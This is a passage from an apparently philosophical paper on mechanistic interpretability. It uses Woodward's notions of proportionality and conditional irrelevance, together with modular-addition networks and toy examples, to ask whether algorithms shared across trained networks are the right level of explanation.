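These fits are weak evidence because they were all made after the results were known. A better test would be to shrink the permutation networks until they could only just do the task. If Cao and Yamins are right, the split between algorithms should then narrow or disappear. One could also train the networks for much longer with a penalty on large weights and see whether they converge as their margins grow. Bali and colleagues found that shrinking the weights made attention heads more alike across seeds, which is encouraging, but they compared heads rather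 than algorithms.

### What a common cause explains

Any of these explanations would help to answer Kim, who argued that evidence about one realizer carries over to another only if the two have something in common. Networks that differ only in seed share a task, a set of examples and a training method. If these reliably lead to angle addition, then finding it in fifty networks is a reason to expect it in the next one. That reason doesn't extend to a network trained very differently or built by hand.

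But the common cause also provides a rival explanation of why the networks succeed. We can explain why a hundred networks all add correctly by saying that training adjusted each one until it did, without mentioning angles. The networks share their training as much as their algorithm, so the claim that what networks with the same algorithm share explains their behaviour gives no reason to cite the algorithm rather than the training.

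The algorithm explains how a network gets from 100 and 50 to 37, while training explains why there are networks that use this algorithm. Changing the angle for *a* + *b* changes the network's output, but once the weights are fixed, how they were learned makes no difference. If we copy them into a new network that has never been trained, it will give the same answers.

The two explanations often form a chain, in which training produces the algorithm and the algorithm produces the answers. But training can also explain why networks succeed at the same task when they don't share an algorithm. Li and colleagues' five GPT-2 models, for example, used different algorithms, but their training explains why all five succeeded on 25 permutations. Only two could handle 50, and the difference between the models' algorithms explains why. Training doesn't, because all five were trained in much the same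 way.

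## Whether universality makes the algorithm the proportionate level

If some networks share an algorithm that explains behaviour they have in common, but their circuits differ in relevant ways, the argument concludes that algorithmic variables are the proportionate level at which to explain these networks. This step is harder to justify than it looks, because universality comes from comparing networks, while proportionality depends on what makes a difference to an effect within a given system.

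### Red and scarlet

The philosopher Stephen Yablo explained proportionality with a pigeon that pecks only at red targets, whatever their shade. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. Yablo held that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, keeps the idea of proportionality but changes the standard. He accepts that the scarlet colour caused the pecking, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have prevented it. But this claim leaves out how the pigeon responds to other shades of red. Other things being equal, he says, we should prefer the explanation that more fully shows what the effect depends on.

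By this standard, a very detailed explanation can be as good as a simple one. A list of every shade, with a note of whether the pigeon pecks at it, is longer than "it pecks at red" but captures the same dependence. Proportionality therefore permits the coarser description without requiring it. Woodward argues only that a higher-level explanation can be no worse than a complete lower-level one, not that it would be better.

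He thinks this is enough, partly because nobody can produce most of the lower-level explanations. No one has derived the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, for example. This reason is weaker for small neural networks, because anyone who has the weights of an addition network can compute its answer to every sum, change an activation and compute them all again. On Woodward's standard, an explanation in terms of the angles could at best equal this enormous calculation. To rank the explanation higher, one has to adopt something like Yablo's stricter standard or give some weight to economy.

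### Variation within a network and between networks

Woodward uses the term *conditional irrelevance* for the relation that allows an explanation to leave details out. Let A stand for the algorithmic variables and C for the detailed state of the circuit that realizes them. The circuit's details are conditionally irrelevant to the output if

Output(A = a, C = c) = Output(A = a, C = c′)

for every value *a* and any two circuit states *c* and *c*′ that both realize it. In other words, once we fix the algorithmic variables, further interventions on the circuit leave the output unchanged. Changing A must still be able to change the output, and so must changing C when nobody holds A fixed.

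Gases come close to meeting this condition. Once we fix a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, the motion of its individual molecules makes almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Woodward allows for rare exceptions, and for cases where the condition holds only within a limited range. Where the condition fails badly, simple models become impossible. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who say we would then have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

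Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realizability. A temperature is multiply realizable if two arrangements of molecules can produce it, but the molecular details are conditionally irrelevant only if every arrangement that produces it has the same effect.

The gap Woodward describes is even wider in artificial neural networks, which he was not writing about, because changing the seed is a different kind of variation from intervening on a trained network. In the addition network that represents its angles at frequencies 40, 44 and 53, training has also fitted the later weights to those frequencies. If we rewrote the angles at frequency 2 and left the later weights alone, the network would presumably fail.

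That failure would not violate Woodward's condition, because an angle at frequency 2 does not realize any algorithmic variable in this network. To test the condition, we would need an intervention such as shifting activity among neurons tuned to frequency 40 while holding fixed the angle they jointly represent. Training a hundred networks from different seeds does not test the condition in any of them.

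### An algorithm can have one property without the other

Two invented examples show that an algorithm can be universal without being the proportionate level of explanation, and vice versa. Imagine a hundred networks that add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Ninety-nine of them add *b* and *c* first. The other computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. It stores *s* as the sum of two neurons' activations, and the next layer reads only that sum. Given 4, 5 and 3, the two neurons could hold 9 and 0, or 7 and 2, and the output would be 12 either way. If we change *s* to 10, the output becomes 13.

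This network's output depends on *s*, and once *s* is fixed, the split between the neurons makes no difference to it. The network's algorithm is therefore at a proportionate level for explaining the output, even though no other network uses that algorithm. Retraining the other ninety-nine networks to use it would not improve the explanation.

Now suppose a hundred networks all compute *s* first and store it in two neurons, but their next layer can read at most 10 from each neuron. They were trained only on examples where *s* was 10 or less, and they all get these right. Depending on the seed, some networks divide *s* evenly between the neurons and others put all of it in one. Given 8, 6 and 3, the even networks hold 7 and 7 and correctly answer 17. The others hold 14 and 0, so the next layer reads only 10 of the 14 and they answer 13.

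All hundred networks use the same algorithm on their training inputs, but the split, not the algorithm, explains which of them fail on larger numbers. We could also confirm this within a single network by moving activity from one neuron to the other while keeping *s* at 14, which would change the answer from 17 to 13. The algorithm is universal in this group and proportionate to the networks' success on small numbers, where the split makes no difference, but it isn't proportionate to their errors.

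An explanation can be useful without being universal. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe an image model, CLIP, that would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and predict, and would have done so even if no other model had such neurons.

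### What universality adds

Universality makes an explanation more general, since an account of one network applies to others. It is less clear whether this makes it a better explanation of the original network. The philosopher Brad Weslake has argued that higher-level explanations can be better because they apply to more possible systems. The ideal gas law, for instance, holds in our quantum world and would also hold in one that obeyed Newton's mechanics.

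Woodward objects that the possibility of a world in which little men push molecules around so that gases obey the law does nothing to deepen the law's explanation of real gases. He thinks the law explains their behaviour because certain general features of our world's physics are enough to produce it, whatever the remaining details. By the same reasoning, angle addition explains a network's answers because of what happens inside that network, and finding it in other networks doesn't make it any more responsible for those answers.

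Other trained networks are real, however, and we may want to explain their success too. Woodward observes that scientists mostly explain repeatable phenomena, not single events in full detail. The electric field around an actual charged wire depends on irregularities in the wire and on other charges nearby. Physicists avoid these complications by explaining only the part of the field due to the charge along the wire. Similarly, someone who asks why networks trained in a certain way add correctly has chosen to explain an effect that leaves out each network's particular frequencies.

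Proportionality is probably the best way to connect universality with the level of explanation. If many networks share an algorithm, there may be a repeatable effect for it to explain. But the connection depends on choosing that effect as the one to explain, and the circuit's details may still matter for explaining other effects.

Universality is also evidence about which details can vary. If networks with three, four and five circles all add correctly, none of these numbers is necessary. Such comparisons suggest which details an explanation could omit, and researchers can then check by intervening. But changing the random seed produces only the combinations of details that training can reach, so details that never vary might still be unnecessary, as the shared spatial filters of image classifiers seem to be.

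### Why stop at the algorithm?

If the right level of explanation were the one most widely shared across networks, it would be the function they compute rather than the algorithm. All networks that add correctly modulo 113 compute the same function, whether they add angles, find the ordinary total first or look up the answer in a table. Anyone who argues from universality to the level of algorithms therefore needs another reason to prefer the algorithm to the function.

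Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises a similar problem for proportionality. She first shows that a simple version of the requirement doesn't favour higher levels. We can define a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause matches exactly one value of the effect, even though scarlet is as specific as before.

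One could exclude this variable by requiring a cause to cover all the ways the effect might come about. But if the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum, the best explanation of its pecking at the scarlet target would then be that there was a red target or food or tickling or stimulation. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia". By the same standard, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits just by citing an increase in foxes, but would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buried the warrens.

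Woodward replies that these causes should be separate variables because they can vary independently. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from pecking at red targets but not from pecking when tickled, and an explanation that combines the causes leaves this out. Franklin-Hall had considered explanations with several variables and objected that a version using only scarlet and cyan would then do as well as one using red, so the standard would no longer favour the higher level. Woodward would reject that version because it omits the other shades, but he accepts that a complete list of shades would do as well as red.

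His reply also applies to networks. Deleting one entry from a table of answers spoils one sum, while deleting one frequency from a network that adds angles weakens its scores for many sums. A description of the function has no variables between the input and the output, so it can't predict either result. The function is therefore too coarse to explain how a network responds to internal changes.

This is a good reason to look below the function, but it would be just as good if only one network had ever existed. It also isn't a reason to stop at the algorithm, because the effects of some internal changes depend on the circuit.

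### Three descriptions of 8 + 6

Modular addition shows how the best stopping point depends on the effect. We can describe a network that uses the Pizza algorithm in at least three ways:

- **The function:** it adds numbers modulo 12.
- **The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem:** each of several frequencies narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood, and the network adds up their scores.
- **The Pizza formula:** on each circle, the score of an answer *c* is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

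All three predict that the network will answer 2 when given 8 and 6. The table below applies the Pizza formula to this pair and three others with the same answer, using a single circle laid out like a clock face.

| Pair | Angle between the numbers | Score of the right answer | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 8 and 6 | 60° | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 9 and 5 | 120° | 0.50 | 0.07 |
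| 10 and 4 | 180° | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The function can't explain why the scores fall, since the answer is 2 in every row. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem explains why a network benefits from several frequencies, but it doesn't imply that 10 and 4 will be difficult. The theorem also covers networks that receive the two numbers' embeddings joined end to end, and these have no special trouble with opposite pairs. Only the Pizza formula predicts the weak scores. Even with 59 numbers, it gives two that are 29 steps apart on a circle less than 3 per cent of the full score.

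The table is also a small test of conditional irrelevance. In all four rows, the angle for the sum is 60 degrees. If the network has enough other circles to get every sum right, this angle is all we need from the clock-face circle to explain which answer the network favours. But the angle doesn't fully explain the strength of the score, which still varies when the angle is fixed. Adding a second algorithmic variable, the distance of the average from the centre of the circle, would let us determine the score, but the description would no longer fit networks that receive the embeddings joined end to end.

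Different effects therefore call for different amounts of detail:

| What we want to explain | The coarsest description that captures it |
|---|---|
| Why the answer is 2 for 8 + 6 but 3 for 8 + 7 | The function |
| Why several frequencies work better than one | The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem |
| Why 10 + 4 gets a weaker score than 7 + 7 | The Pizza formula |
| Which sums a network with three circles gets wrong | The Pizza formula and the three frequencies |
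| What happens if we disable one particular neuron | The circuit |

The function gives only a shallow explanation of the answers. It relates them to the inputs, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. The explanation of the errors mixes an algorithm with some facts about the circuit. Woodward expects such mixtures to be common. He argues that facts about neurons probably matter to many psychological effects even after we have fixed the psychological variables, so an explanation that includes both kinds of fact will be better than a purely psychological one. Even gases need more than one level of explanation, because explaining their specific heats requires quantum mechanics.

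What a group of networks shares also depends on which networks are in it. A group of Pizza networks shares the Pizza formula. If we add networks that receive their inputs end to end, the group shares only the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and if we add one that looks up its answers in a table, the group shares only the function the networks compute. The original Pizza networks still give 10 + 4 a weak score for the same reason as before, so the right level for explaining that score cannot depend on which other networks are in the group.

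The group matters when we want to explain something about the whole group, such as why all its networks add correctly. For that we need something that applies to all of them, which may be an algorithm or just the fact that training rewarded correct answers. But if some of the networks do worse than others on 10 + 4, the explanation must involve something they don't share.

### Algorithms without universality

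Some of the best published arguments for explaining networks by their algorithms don't rely on universality. Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in which a computational model identifies the relevant causes.

Geiger and colleagues value algorithms mainly as a guide to prediction and control, but they also suggest why trained networks might have algorithms worth finding. A network that has to handle new examples may need a compact general method, and people who want to describe a task briefly look for such methods too. This argument could help explain universality, but it applies equally well to a single network. Geiger and colleagues add that predicting how a system will adapt to new tasks requires some knowledge of how it learns, which a description of its current algorithm may leave out.

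Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie explanations even more closely to individual models. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to a model, on a given range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's own, so getting the outputs right is not enough. They regard this as a property at the algorithmic level, but it doesn't depend on what any other model does. If two networks carried out the same steps in different layers, an explanation faithful to one would need adjusting to be faithful to the other.

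Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that each model has a unique ideal explanation, which researchers try to approximate. Some philosophers defend the truth of scientific theories by arguing that it would be a miracle if a badly wrong theory kept making successful predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this argument to conclude that an explanation that keeps predicting a network's activations, even when researchers intervene, is probably close to the truth.

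This is a reasonable argument for approximate truth but a weaker one for uniqueness, because more than one explanation can predict well, as with the tiny XOR networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a faithful explanation is the 2023 account of modular addition by Nanda's group, but researchers have since disagreed about which components do the multiplying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing a critical system's safety, for instance, may take a more exact explanation than steering a model roughly in the right direction.

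### Using several levels

Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one correct decomposition, and they compare the situation to neuroscience. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and also the product of another, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more truly mechanistic, so they expect researchers to need several levels.

Their view that the useful level depends on the inquirer's purpose fits the modular addition examples well, though it doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A researcher can ask about the answer to 10 + 4 or about the strength of its score, but whichever they choose, the angle for the sum doesn't determine the strength. Woodward similarly says that our interests help select the effect, while the world determines which details are irrelevant to it.

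*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should study function, algorithm and implementation together, because findings at one level can correct mistakes at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood what the parts did much better once they had hypotheses about the steps involved. In language models, researchers found layers that carry factual information, yet changing those layers did not always edit the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of how the model recalls a fact might have prevented this mistaken expectation.

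They also note that some levels of description are easier for people to understand and to find in models of different sizes. This is a practical reason to look for shared algorithms, even if being shared doesn't make an algorithm proportionate. But researchers still need to study circuits, even if they care only about which algorithm a network uses. For example, the evidence that supposed Clocks work much like Pizzas came from measuring the values that enter individual neurons.
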